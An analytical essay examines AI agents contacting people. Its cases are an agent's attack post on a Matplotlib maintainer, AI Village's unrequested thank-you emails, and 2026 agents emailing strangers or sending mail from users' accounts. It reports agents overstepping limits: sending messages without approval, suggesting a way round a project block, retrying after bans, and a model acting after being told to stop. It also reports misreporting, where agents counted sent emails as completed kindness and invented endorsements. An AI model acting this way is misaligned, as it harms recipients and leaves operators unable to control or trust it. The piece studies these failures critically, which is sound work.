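On 11 February, blog posts went up at 01:38, 05:38, 07:37, 09:37, 11:37, 13:37 and 15:37 UTC. The gaps were two or four hours to within a minute, which strongly suggests a timer. The 05:38 post was *Two Hours of War*, the agent's gloating follow-up, so it was probably a routine progress report. The attack itself went up at 05:21, which doesn't fit the pattern. A separate scheduled check for GitHub mentions or a message from the operator could have triggered it.

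The writing style shows that a model wrote the attack. It has the usual signs of model writing, such as heavy bolding and short lead-in questions, and a second post of about 1,000 words followed seventeen minutes later. The operator's post, by contrast, rambles and has spelling mistakes. None of this shows who, if anyone, asked the model to write the attack.

Shambaugh also argues that a troll would not have had the agent apologise and would probably have launched more attacks. He adds that there was little reason to expect the post to go viral, which weakens the idea of a publicity stunt. These points are reasonable, but he is less convincing when he treats the attack staying online alongside the apology as a sign that the operator was absent. By the operator's account, the agent passed on the negative feedback and the operator advised it to be professional. The operator could have used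 the same message to tell it to delete the post.

Shambaugh's evidence for a directed attack is mostly about the operator's credibility. The operator was anonymous, waited six days and could have sent the agent instructions at any time. The account may be invented, including the SOUL.md. The agent published a matching copy of the file, without its last several lines, in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". The operator also controlled that website, so the match is not independent confirmation. Shambaugh also considered whether someone wanted to profit from the cryptocurrency named after the agent, but thought opportunistic outsiders had more likely created it.

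### The case for a human behind the attack

Directing the attack would have taken very little instruction. Shambaugh had pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece through their own websites. ag, a commenter on The Shamblog, replied that the operator would have asked for "an emotional response arguing against discrimination" rather than a hit piece. That request sounds harmless, and the attack reads very much like an answer to it. Such a request would also suit an operator who usually wrote five to ten words, and who would later have had good reason to leave it out of their account.

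Évelyne, another reader of The Shamblog, suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and retaliated in character. She also thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts for the agent to have written it alone. Her point about tone is weaker, because the agent was also combative twelve hours later, when it suggested evading a possible block by another project. The operator may have been behind that suggestion too.

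The lack of precedent gave people another reason to doubt that the agent had acted on its own. In *Who opened the door?*, chaosguru noted that this would be the first confirmed case of an agent carrying out such a campaign outside a laboratory, "if it was actually autonomous". This argument is weaker now than it was in February. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents in simulated workplaces. In one run, GPT-5.5 discovered a fictional founder's fraud and warned his investors after he had told it to stop taking actions. The result shows that a model can report its user to outsiders without anyone asking it to, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens because the researchers were searching for failures.

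#### What the Moltbook study found

As evidence for a human impostor, Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook, the forum for agents, came from humans masquerading as bots. The study's actual finding was narrower. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and that a human who steps in would disturb the rhythm. The measure, called the coefficient of variation, is

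standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced, and revised the results within five days:

| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
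| Minimum posts per account | 3 | 5 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The famous figure is therefore a share of the accounts that posted often enough to classify, not a share of activity. A real agent's posting rhythm becomes irregular when its owner tells it to post immediately or when it reacts to events with no human involved, so "human-influenced" does not necessarily mean that a human was posing as a bot. Rathbun's nine blog posts between 01:38 and 15:37 on 11 February score about 0.6, in the ambiguous range, even though a timer apparently triggered most of them.

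The later version also has less supporting evidence. In the earlier one, Li found that accounts with irregular timing posted more promotional content and more often had owners with no Twitter followers. In the later one, neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing. Li then relied mainly on evidence from a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li's explanation is inconsistent. Li writes that every agent needed its owner's help to log in again, then attributes a later surge of accounts with regular timing to their not needing manual reconfiguration.

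Li's study of viral content gives the sceptics stronger evidence. None of the six viral themes it examined, which included an agents' religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account. People share the most dramatic output, and a human who wants attention can have an agent produce it. The attack on Shambaugh was also dramatic, so its fame is a reason to look harder for human involvement.

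#### How likely is a directed attack?

An autonomous attack is still the most likely explanation. The agent had standing instructions to blog about its work, a file with instructions not to back down and an operator who told it to handle replies alone, so it needed no further order. But much of Shambaugh's evidence fits a directed attack equally well, and the rest depends heavily on the word of the operator, who has the most to lose. Shambaugh's 20% estimate for a directed attack looks too low. Even if the operator sent a one-line request, the agent probably supplied the research, the accusations and the plan to appeal to other maintainers, so some of the misjudgment would still be its own.

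Later accounts often omit the uncertainty over whether the agent wrote the attack autonomously. Lynch and colleagues introduce the case as a real-world warning about an autonomous agent that tried to coerce a maintainer. Willison (2026), a software developer, had written a day after the attack that the agent was "autonomous enough" to respond to the closure with a blog post.

### Which records would settle it

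Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog, wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." The most useful record would be the transcript of the session that produced the attack, especially the period between the closure of the pull request and 05:21. It would show whether a scheduled task or a message from the operator came first. An investigator would have to avoid mistaking the scheduled task's instruction for a human's message.

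The history of SOUL.md would show where the combative lines came from. Shambaugh had asked for it before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version. A full set of session logs should include any edits the agent made to the file with its tools, and a line with no matching edit probably came from the operator. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* reports that OpenClaw also records the model's provider, version and thinking level. Its record of the system prompt, the standing text the model receives, may not survive reliably. The operator controlled all these files, so a sceptic could still question them.

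A copy held by the model's provider would be much harder to fake. Switching between providers prevented any one of them from seeing everything, but the provider whose model wrote the attack must have received the text that led to it. That text would normally include the recent conversation and the version of SOUL.md in use at the time. The operator hasn't publicly named the provider. If it was Anthropic, and its 2025 default of deleting data after 30 days still applied, the copy would have been deleted around 13 March 2026 unless someone had asked Anthropic to preserve it.

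## The AI Village thank-you emails, reconstructed from logs

The thank-you emails came from AI Village, a project in which agents built on models from several companies each get a computer and share a group chat. Sage, an American nonprofit, runs it and publishes almost everything the agents do on a website called AI Digest. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million steps from the agents' computers, with screenshots, so this case has the session logs that the Matplotlib case lacks. The operator is also known, because Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, gave the agents their instruction under his own name.

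The logs still need careful reading, because Sage left out the raw prompts and AI Digest advises researchers to check agents' reports of their own actions against the screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most readable account of the week, which is also the least reliable. It carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies, and the models that write these summaries have no access to what happens inside the agents' computer sessions. At least one date in it is wrong, and correcting that date changes the explanation of why the emails stopped.

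### What counted as an act of kindness

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a loop much like OpenClaw's, except that most agents work by clicking and typing and get a new screenshot after each action. After about 40 actions, an agent updates its notes and starts a new session. The organisers usually send one message to launch a goal and one to four more during the week. In the summer of 2025 they stopped letting the public write in the group chat, so the agents' plans are, in Binksmith's words, "probably their own invention".

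On Monday 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave the ten agents a goal for the holiday week. He asked them to perform as many acts of kindness as they could, for a variety of people, and advised them to try many directions at once. An act counted only if the agent got "confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message, which contained no rule about contacting strangers.

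The two parts of this goal are in tension. An agent could best satisfy the confirmation rule by helping a few people who had asked for something, because they would probably say thank you, but focusing on "as many" would lead it to look for something quick and repeatable. According to the site's narrative, within minutes Claude Haiku 4.5 had taken on thanking people in AI and Claude Opus 4.5 had taken on emailing open-source maintainers.

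The agents checked their work by confirming that each email had gone out. Under a procedure they called "Law M", an agent clicked Send, looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice, opened the Sent folder and confirmed that the number of messages had risen by one. This solved a real problem with unsent emails. AI Digest's model-written profile *Claude Opus 4.5* describes that agent's habit of ending a session one step early, for instance by typing an email and never clicking Send. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had once reported sending emails for its online shop when it had sent none.

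So the agents had good reason to want proof of sending, and at some point they began treating that proof, rather than the recipient's thanks, as the test of a completed act. None of the published extracts shows an agent deciding to make this change. Forgetting the goal is a weak explanation, because Binksmith says the organisers keep a reminder of the current goal in each agent's standing instructions, although the wording of the December reminder isn't public. An agent could get proof of sending within seconds, without waiting for a stranger to thank it.

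GPT-5.2's thank-you email to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, had a subject line ending in "(no reply needed)", and the message repeated the point. This was considerate towards the recipients, but it discouraged them from replying, and only a reply could have made the email count.

### The week in numbers

| Date | Emails and totals in the site's narrative |
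|---|---|
| 22 December | Haiku 24, Opus 11 |
| 23 December | Haiku 31, Opus 12, a Claude Sonnet agent 14 (to craft bloggers) |
| 24 December | Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, Brendan Eich and Paul Graham; running total 118 |
| 25 December | Haiku wrote to Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton; running total 157 |
| 26 December | Binksmith banned unrequested emails |

It is unclear whether the running totals cover the whole group or only Haiku. The figures for the first two days add up to 92 across three agents. If 118 was the group's total, the agents slowed to 26 acts between them on Christmas Eve, but if it was Haiku's own, Haiku sped up to 63 that day. Another profile, AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, credits Haiku with more than a hundred appreciation emails, which fits either reading. The site's one-line summary of the week gives "hundreds" of emails for the whole group. Some of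 the acts may not have been emails, because a few agents answered viewers' requests or offered technical help. A reasonable estimate is between about 150 and a few hundred emails.

Few people replied. DeepSeek-V3.2 received two replies overnight, one from Binksmith, who pointed out a technical limitation in something the model had made. The only confirmed thanks in the narrative came from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who wrote back warmly about her chair-caning business. Under the rule in Binksmith's message, the score would therefore be 1 rather than 157. The agents took Blake's reply as encouragement and carried on.

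They also ignored his advice to spread out. On Christmas Eve, Haiku had written to Torvalds, who created Linux, and Eich, who created JavaScript. The next day, Opus listed both men as candidates for its next email.

### The email to Rob Pike

Rob Pike co-created the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. He was the third person Opus thanked on Christmas Day, after Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. Opus sent the three emails about 15 minutes apart.

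In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the site's own data. He downloaded everything a replay page had loaded into his browser, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extract the entries about Pike.

Pike had not given Opus his email address. Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, stores an email address with every change. GitHub users can hide their address from their profile, but anyone who adds ".patch" to a change's URL gets a plain-text version that includes the author's email. According to the narrative, Opus discovered this trick on Christmas Eve. The next day it used the trick on a change to Go's code.

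By 18:37 UTC, Opus had typed Pike's address into a new Gmail message, but its session ended before it could add anything else. It opened another session, entered the subject line and stopped again. At 18:39 it reported that it still had to write the body and complete the check "58 → 59 in Sent", which would confirm that the email had been sent.

In the third session, it typed six paragraphs about Pike's career using a tool that simulates a keyboard, but it didn't take a screenshot to check that they had appeared. It finished in the fourth session. At 18:43 it announced "Act #3 COMPLETE", citing as evidence the click, the notice, the rise from 58 to 59, and the email at the top of the folder, timestamped 10:43 AM. It then began looking for a fourth person.

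Pike's screenshot confirms the sending time. His mail program showed 5:43 AM, which matches 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead, such as Sydney's. It was therefore already 26 December where Pike was, although the email opened with "On this Christmas Day" and Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, writes that Pike woke up to it on Christmas morning.

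Nothing in Opus's four reports suggests that it considered whether Pike would want the email. It called him "a legendary figure" and researched his languages, editors and books, but his opinion of language models would have been more useful. Hawking describes Pike as a thoughtful sceptic of the hype around language models, so he was unlikely to welcome an email from one.

### What the recipients objected to

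Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with the words "Fuck you people". He accused the AI industry of wrecking the planet, spending trillions on equipment that nobody can recycle and "blowing up society". Opus had praised him for showing that good solutions come from removing complexity, and he seems to have been angriest that "vile machines" should thank him for "striving for simpler software". He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

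Pike would presumably have been just as angry at the same email from any other AI project. Opus signed the email with its model name, which helped direct anger at Anthropic. Willison saw people blaming the company, though it had no part in sending the email.

Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) sympathises with Pike but recalls that in the 1980s he designed Mark V. Shaney, an early text generator that posted to an online singles group. The program built sentences by repeatedly choosing a word that had followed the previous two words somewhere in its sample text. Many readers took Shaney for a person, whereas Opus identified itself as an AI model. The comparison is a fair tease, but it doesn't answer Pike's complaint, which was about the technology's cost and its effects on society, not about machines producing text.

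Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received his email from Haiku. In *Thanks AI!*, he compared it to a child's homework assignment to write to a public figure, and objected that it expressed "an emotion unfelt". He then sarcastically thanked the makers of AI for pirating creative work, destroying education, raising electricity bills and eliminating entry-level jobs. His last complaint was closest to his own experience, a prediction that agents would flood the remaining channels of human communication until people had to treat every message from someone not physically present as suspect.

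Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the web framework React, replied to Opus that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked it to pass this on to the whole village and confirm that it had. Van Rossum's reply was "Stop." These two objections are narrower than Pike's and Hickey's, and much easier for an operator to satisfy, because both men wanted the emails to end and did not complain about the electricity or the jobs.

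Both replies became public because Sage publishes the agents' correspondence by default. The email to Pike had a notice at the bottom warning him of this. A recipient who wanted to complain privately therefore had to find a person at Sage to contact instead of replying to the email.

### The 300 emails of the previous autumn

Before the Christmas emails, the agents had used email to promote two projects. On 20 October 2025 the organisers asked them to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and they built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. On 3 November the organisers asked them to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they built a copy of the New York Times game Connections.

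Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. The agents also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Willison quotes an earlier version of the post, in which Tekofsky wrote that the agents "sent" the 300 emails.

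The false claims began after Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity and the only organization to answer, turned the agents down in separate replies from two representatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that this was "social proof". It later wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and that a senior director had tested it. Haiku wrote in its emails that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received and still had it in its notes, but later wrote that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally".

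In their emails about the puzzle game, the agents were fairly accurate at first, but most began making things up after five to ten emails. Haiku claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. However, Tekofsky judged all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails truthful. She found no stated intention to deceive in any agent's written reasoning.

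AI Digest's model-written summary of the poverty campaign lists zero responses, although Heifer refused twice. The mistake is small, but those refusals were the best information the agents had about how charities saw their emails.

That autumn, several hundred people were spared emails because the agents could not find their real addresses. Opus 4.5 joined the project on 25 November, and within a month it could find the hidden address of almost any programmer with public code. Its thank-you notes were also more truthful than the autumn emails, at least in the case of Pike, whose listed achievements are real. Better models had fixed the two faults that Tekofsky's post discussed, but the reaction to the thank-you notes was far worse than the reaction to the autumn emails.

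### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Willison objected to letting agents send emails "without any human review" to people who had nothing to do with the experiment. He argued that the decision to take up a stranger's time should remain with a human. He expects agents to make mistakes, and thought that a concern with errors "completely misses the point".

Binksmith replied on Twitter that the team gives agents email accounts to learn how well they perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Hawking quotes him calling such observation "generally valuable and important". He expected the time wasted by the emails to be "pretty minimal", but conceded that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty goal and that other people's reactions were "more negative than we would have predicted".

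He is right that the emails took up little time. If 157 people each spent a minute on one, the total is less than three hours. This is relevant to Willison's complaint about wasted time, but it is a poor answer to the recipients. Pike and Hickey were angry about what the email represented, and Hickey feared a flood, which could come from thousands of operators who each consider their own contribution minimal.

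The research argument for allowing outside contact is stronger. Agents in the Village had raised about $2,000 for charity and recruited 39 people for an experiment, and they couldn't have done either without contacting humans. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the project to a field site, where researchers learn things that a controlled test would miss. A complete ban on outside contact would prevent some of that learning.

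With human review, the team would have lost much less information. If a person had read the drafts on 22 December, the team would still have learned that the agents chose mass thank-you notes, sought out famous programmers and counted sent messages as acts of kindness. It would not have learned how the strangers reacted, but they hadn't agreed to be studied. Reviewing a few hundred short emails would also have taken Sage a few hours, about as much time as the emails took from everyone else.

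Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, lists the spam among events that "could have been foreseen", though she adds that the severity of any particular failure is hard to predict. Some arithmetic supports her on the first point. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1% of recipients would object publicly and that they decide independently of one another. The chance that a single email causes no public objection is then 0.99. For 150 emails,

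chance of at least one public objection = 1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78.

Sending 150 emails therefore carries a 78% chance of at least one objection, even if each email has only a 1% chance of drawing one. The chance passes 50% at 69 emails. The chance of two or more objections is about 44%, and two recipients, Pike and Hickey, did object in public. If the rate were 0.1% per email, the chance of at least one objection would fall to 14%.

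Nobody knows the real rate of objections, and the recipients weren't a random sample. The agents picked famous programmers, who have large audiences and, in some cases, well-known views on AI. That probably made a public objection more likely than among ordinary recipients, and certainly made any objection more likely to spread.

### Why the emails stopped

According to the site, Opus found the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum at 18:10 on Christmas Day, and Binksmith "formalized" a rule the next day. In this account, the agents learned from the people they had annoyed, and the organisers then confirmed the lesson.

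The logs show that Opus emailed van Rossum at 18:28 that day, so it can't have read his complaint at 18:10. An agent's message in the same narrative also says the two complaints validate "Adam's new policy", which Adam Binksmith introduced on 26 December. If only the date is wrong, Opus found the complaints ten minutes after Binksmith introduced the policy. The agents stopped sending the emails because the organisers told them to.

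The autumn emails support this reading, because two clear refusals from Heifer had led to more emails and bolder claims. A single "Stop." is unlikely to have ended a campaign that was still growing.

At 18:00 UTC on 26 December, the agents received an instruction not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They quickly dropped their campaigns and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. This complied with the wording but would have brought them back into contact with many of the same maintainers. At 18:37 Binksmith extended the ban to pull requests and comments on GitHub.

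Two minutes later, according to the narrative, the agents were writing a guide to "pull-based, consent-centric kindness", in which people ask for help before an agent offers any. GPT-5.1 described kindness that nobody can decline as "just pressure with a smile". After a member of the public suggested a website where people could request help, the agents built a working form with a consent checkbox and asked Binksmith to approve it. They spent that afternoon checking Gmail for his reply, but none came.

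The agents could explain what was wrong with unrequested kindness within an hour of hearing that it was forbidden, but hundreds of emails had not prompted them to do so. The new guide is weak evidence that they would apply the idea to a new situation without a rule, and the brief turn to GitHub is some evidence that they wouldn't.

Sage later adopted roughly what Willison had asked for. By mid-2026, agents had to submit the recipient and text of any outreach to the organisers, who approved it only if it would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Binksmith explained that agents often overestimated this value or failed to consider it. Agents could still reply to people who wrote first, and message AI systems outside the Village, without approval. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5* mentions one request, concerning a directory, that the organisers denied.

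Even this arrangement depends on the agents' cooperation. After a refusal, the software instructs the agent not to send the message, but the agent still has a browser and an internet connection. Willison first wondered why Sage didn't switch off the email accounts, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register for a new one.

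## Agent emails in 2026, as reported by recipients and users

By the summer of 2026, agents not run by research teams were emailing strangers to ask for work, money or conversation. There is much less evidence about them than about AI Village. Recipients published the emails and described their reactions, but the operators' instructions and the session logs mostly stayed private.

A smaller group of complaints came from users, who reported that an assistant had sent a message from their own account without asking them.

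### iLands agents looking for paid work

Most of the publicised emails came from iLands, an app whose users create agents that have lasting memory and can have their own email addresses. An agent uses tokens whenever it acts, and founder Kaixin Tang values 1,000 tokens at a dollar, according to Codega (2026) in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*. When the tokens run low, either the owner pays for more or the agent has to sell something. Codega suspects the agents find few customers inside the app, since anyone who could hire an agent could also create one.

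So the agents looked for customers elsewhere. *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the site showed more than 70,000 active agents on 16 September. They typically asked for $20 to $25. The offers listed in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) included checking an article's facts, describing what exposed surveillance cameras had recorded, and explaining what an AI agent is.

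Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist, got an email telling him that the error page on his website repeated a myth. The sender, "Leo Ashford", identified itself as an AI agent and offered to do similar research for him. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith reported receiving more than a dozen such emails in three days and called them "downright offensive". He thought they had a know-it-all tone, but he was most insulted that software was competing for work he needed.

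The iLands agent favour_ilands later reviewed Smith's article in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, and complained that he gave three different counts: half a dozen emails in two days, over a dozen in three days, and "all of these" in three hours. The counts can be reconciled, since the three-hour figure refers to four emails he had pictured, as Smith (2026) confirmed on Mastodon the same day, and a busy third day would explain the difference between the other two. The agent also wrote that the spammers had contacted "strangers who never asked", whereas it said it published where people came looking. It then invited readers to email it with claims to check.

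Other agents wrote about their own survival. Yun, an agent that emailed the technology site Futurism, wrote that its token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". It had gone 26 days without an order. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, found the effect Dickensian because Yun's profile picture seemed to show a child of about ten or twelve. He accuses agents in his headline of pretending to be children, which is too strong for Yun, since the email said that an AI agent had sent it and the owner may have chosen the picture.

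The best record of an iLands agent at work comes from Valdris, which keeps a public diary on the site. On 11 September it asked Rascal, a site about tabletop games, to announce its short Dungeons & Dragons adventure, priced at 2,500 tokens ($2.50). Codega read the adventure and found that it lacked the monsters' statistics, which the game needs, and never described the mushrooms that players were supposed to collect.

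The next day, Valdris read that another games site, EN World, refuses AI-generated work, and decided not to write to it. On 16 September a member of Rascal's staff replied with the site's policy against AI, without realising that the sender was an agent, although Valdris had disclosed this in its first email. Valdris recorded that Rascal "said no today".

Valdris found a ban and respected it. Yun also reported skipping an outlet with a policy against AI writing. These agents seem to have treated any address without a known ban as open to them. Most people's inboxes have no known ban, so an agent taking this approach finds out whether its email is welcome only after sending it.

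### What iLands changed

Tang didn't answer Smith's first request for comment. By 14 September, the emails included an unsubscribe link. Koebler confirmed that it could block either one sender or all of iLands. Tang apologised on X to Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who had received about 40 emails in a week. Tang wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", and that the company was looking at rate limits and ways to stop several agents from writing to the same person.

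That may well be true, but it doesn't absolve the platform of responsibility. iLands gave tens of thousands of agents email addresses and budgets that shrink with every action, which was enough to lead them to write to strangers without being ordered to.

Antipov reports that some agents promised not to write again without a reply and then repeated their offers. Others tried to open accounts on Mastodon and, when administrators blocked them, sent personal requests to be let in; one bot made 19 attempts.

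Three months later, agents were still emailing unwanted pitches to journalists. In *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, Koebler (2026) reports getting several a day after deliberately not unsubscribing. The agents had responded to failure by pitching articles about how nobody would pay them, including one, priced at $600, about earning nothing from 78 days on a news beat.

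The emails in Koebler's inbox suggest that any limit on the number of agents writing to one person was loose or missing. They don't show how well the unsubscribe link works, since he didn't use it.

When Koebler asked iLands for comment, Tang looked up the platform's dealings with him and restarted some users' agents that had run out of money. A spokesperson also talked to agents that had emailed Koebler, to let them "describe their own experiences". Koebler thought this raised questions about who controls the agents. The restarts also weaken the agents' pleas for survival, because the company can evidently revive an agent that has run out of tokens.

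### Two emails to Bruce Schneier

Agents outside iLands also sent emails. On 2 September, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two he had received. The first came from an agent that called itself Tenner and described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model. It wrote that it had a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human when someone sincerely asked.

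Tenner had spent about twenty hours trying to open accounts and had found that tests to exclude bots, suspicion of its IP address and payment delays always stopped it before anyone checked its identity. It complained that websites treat bots that declare themselves the same way as bots that hide, which rewards hiding, and ended with "No ask."

The second agent, agentatwork, had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required an application, eight included an instruction for bots. The form on the largest of these tells any bot to ignore the rest and type the answer to 24 + 24. People skip this instruction, so an answer of 48 shows that a model filled in the form.

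On one site the instruction was invisible to humans. The agent withheld that site's name because publishing it would ruin the trap, and wrote that it hadn't applied to any of the sites. It showed more consideration for other people's interests than most of the agents in this section. But it also published its survey tool, which others could presumably use to find the site again.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) called the emails "vaguely coherent" and was more amused than annoyed. He guessed that the models' training data presented him as someone to write to with random security problems, and noted that many humans also write to him with them. A reader suggested spreading the word that Schneier doesn't reply to agents before the next training run.

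Neither email named a human who could confirm that the agent had acted alone.

An agent called Kudzu sent a very similar email to 404 Media in late August and got a much colder reception. It had read an article there about whether anyone can tell that an agent acted autonomously, and it offered itself as a documented case. Like Tenner, it had instructions to earn money and had failed. It had spent $147.17 on computing and earned nothing. In *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026), the reporter called the email long, meandering and senseless, and said it was one of many he was getting from agents.

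### Emails about consciousness

On the day Schneier published his two emails, *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*, in Tom's Guide, reported several cases of agents writing to the people who study them. One agent told its recipient, "I’m not trying to convince you of anything".

Sebo, who works on AI consciousness and welfare, first noticed the iLands emails on 9 September. He told 404 Media that nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some contained only questions, such as whether an AI needs a body, but most asked for a donation or paid work. He posted excerpts on X, where he reported that some emails had arrived within half an hour of each other.

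Sebo was an obvious choice for these agents, which were short of tokens, because he has written about whether AI systems might have interests that matter. The emails don't provide much evidence about consciousness, since a model given text about a shrinking token budget is likely to write about running out, whether or not it experiences anything.

On 2 September, the philosopher Toby Ord received an email from "Sam Ellis", who described itself as an AI agent and journalist investigating agents that ask researchers for help or funding. The sender added that a human operator reviewed its decisions about publication. Kgomo points out in *When the Senders Are Machines* that the operator may not have approved the email to Ord. The screenshot of the email also doesn't prove who sent it.

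### Messages sent in the user's own name

Unlike an iLands agent, which writes under its own name, an assistant connected to someone's email account can write under that person's name, and the recipient may have no sign that software was involved.

The most widely seen claim of this kind is also the weakest. In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without permission. Katie Miller shared screenshots of the discussion on X on 20 September, and her post had more than 8.2 million views within two days. *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (Hindustan Times, 20 September 2026) included the phrase "AI went too far" in its headline.

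The evidence that ChatGPT emailed the FBI is a set of screenshots in which it appears to admit sending the email and promise not to repeat such actions. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that anyone sent it. Even if the screenshots are genuine, the admission is weak evidence, because models sometimes report actions they never took, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did in AI Village. The user may also have given an instruction that the screenshots leave out.

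The original message in Gmail's Sent folder, with its technical headers, would show that the email left the account. OpenAI's record of the tool call and the preceding conversation would show whether the user had asked for the email. It is unclear whether OpenAI has examined the claim.

The FBI story isn't absurd, since models have reported their users to outsiders in simulated workplaces. A related complaint concerns ChatGPT's connection to Apple's Messages app. OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026) presents the sending as fact in its title, but its AI-written summary describes a security flaw that "enables" ChatGPT to send messages without approval. The flaw doesn't show that ChatGPT sent any such messages, and it involves a different app from the one in the FBI story.

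The report about Instinct is more believable. Instinct is an invitation-only assistant that can read a user's email, calendar and screen and carry out tasks such as booking travel. In August, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, posted that it had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She then disconnected her email from Instinct. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her conclusion that a single unauthorised action "can reset that trust to zero".

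Stanton was describing her own account under her own name, which makes her a much better witness than an anonymous Reddit user. She played the incident down, calling the assistant "a little naughty". Her description doesn't show whether the assistant ignored a setting, misread a request, or relied on a general permission she had forgotten granting.

Two other testers complained about how Instinct handled their data. Claire Vo disconnected it from her Google account but still got a summary of her inbox hours later. The assistant told her it had stored her emails for later searches. Peter Yang said Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the developers added a tool for that, which they did after public complaints. The company told the Wall Street Journal it was taking the concerns seriously.

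Nobody seems to have complained about receiving Stanton's email. It did damage her confidence that she decides what goes out under her name, which a harmless message can do as much as an embarrassing one.

### Which emails made people angry

Recipients of agents' own emails reacted very differently, although the emails had a lot in common. The table includes two milder accounts, JayJay's, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, and Kgomo's. All the recipients chose to write about their emails, most for an audience interested in technology, so the comparison can suggest patterns but can't measure them.

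| Recipient | Emails from agents | What the agents wanted | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Over a dozen in three days | About $25 for research | Anger |
| Tangermann | Over a dozen in six weeks | Often $20, with pleas about survival | Hostility |
| Codega | One | An announcement of a product | Refusal and ridicule |
| Koebler, on Kudzu | One of many | Coverage | Irritation |
| Koebler, on iLands | Hundreds | Mostly paid articles | Annoyance, some amusement |
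| Sebo | About 40 in a week | Mostly money, some conversation | Public report, no obvious anger |
| JayJay | Two | $20 for research; a marketing conversation | Mild, mixed |
| Kgomo | One | Payment for a short memo | Curiosity |
| Schneier | Two | Nothing | Amusement |

Recipients' reactions correspond most closely to the number of emails they received. The three mildest accounts come from people who wrote about one or two emails, and most of the irritated ones come from people who had received many. But a single thank-you note infuriated Rob Pike, and Codega wrote a scathing response after only one email.

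An agent can't easily see this problem from its side. If 40 different agents each wrote to Sebo once, they were about one in 1,750 of the agents active on iLands, and each could have truthfully promised not to send a second email. If 70,000 agents each sent one email a week to someone on a list of 10,000 well-known people, each person would get an average of seven a week, even though no single agent had pestered anyone. Only the platform can count the total, so limiting how many emails each recipient gets would help more than better behavior by individual agents.

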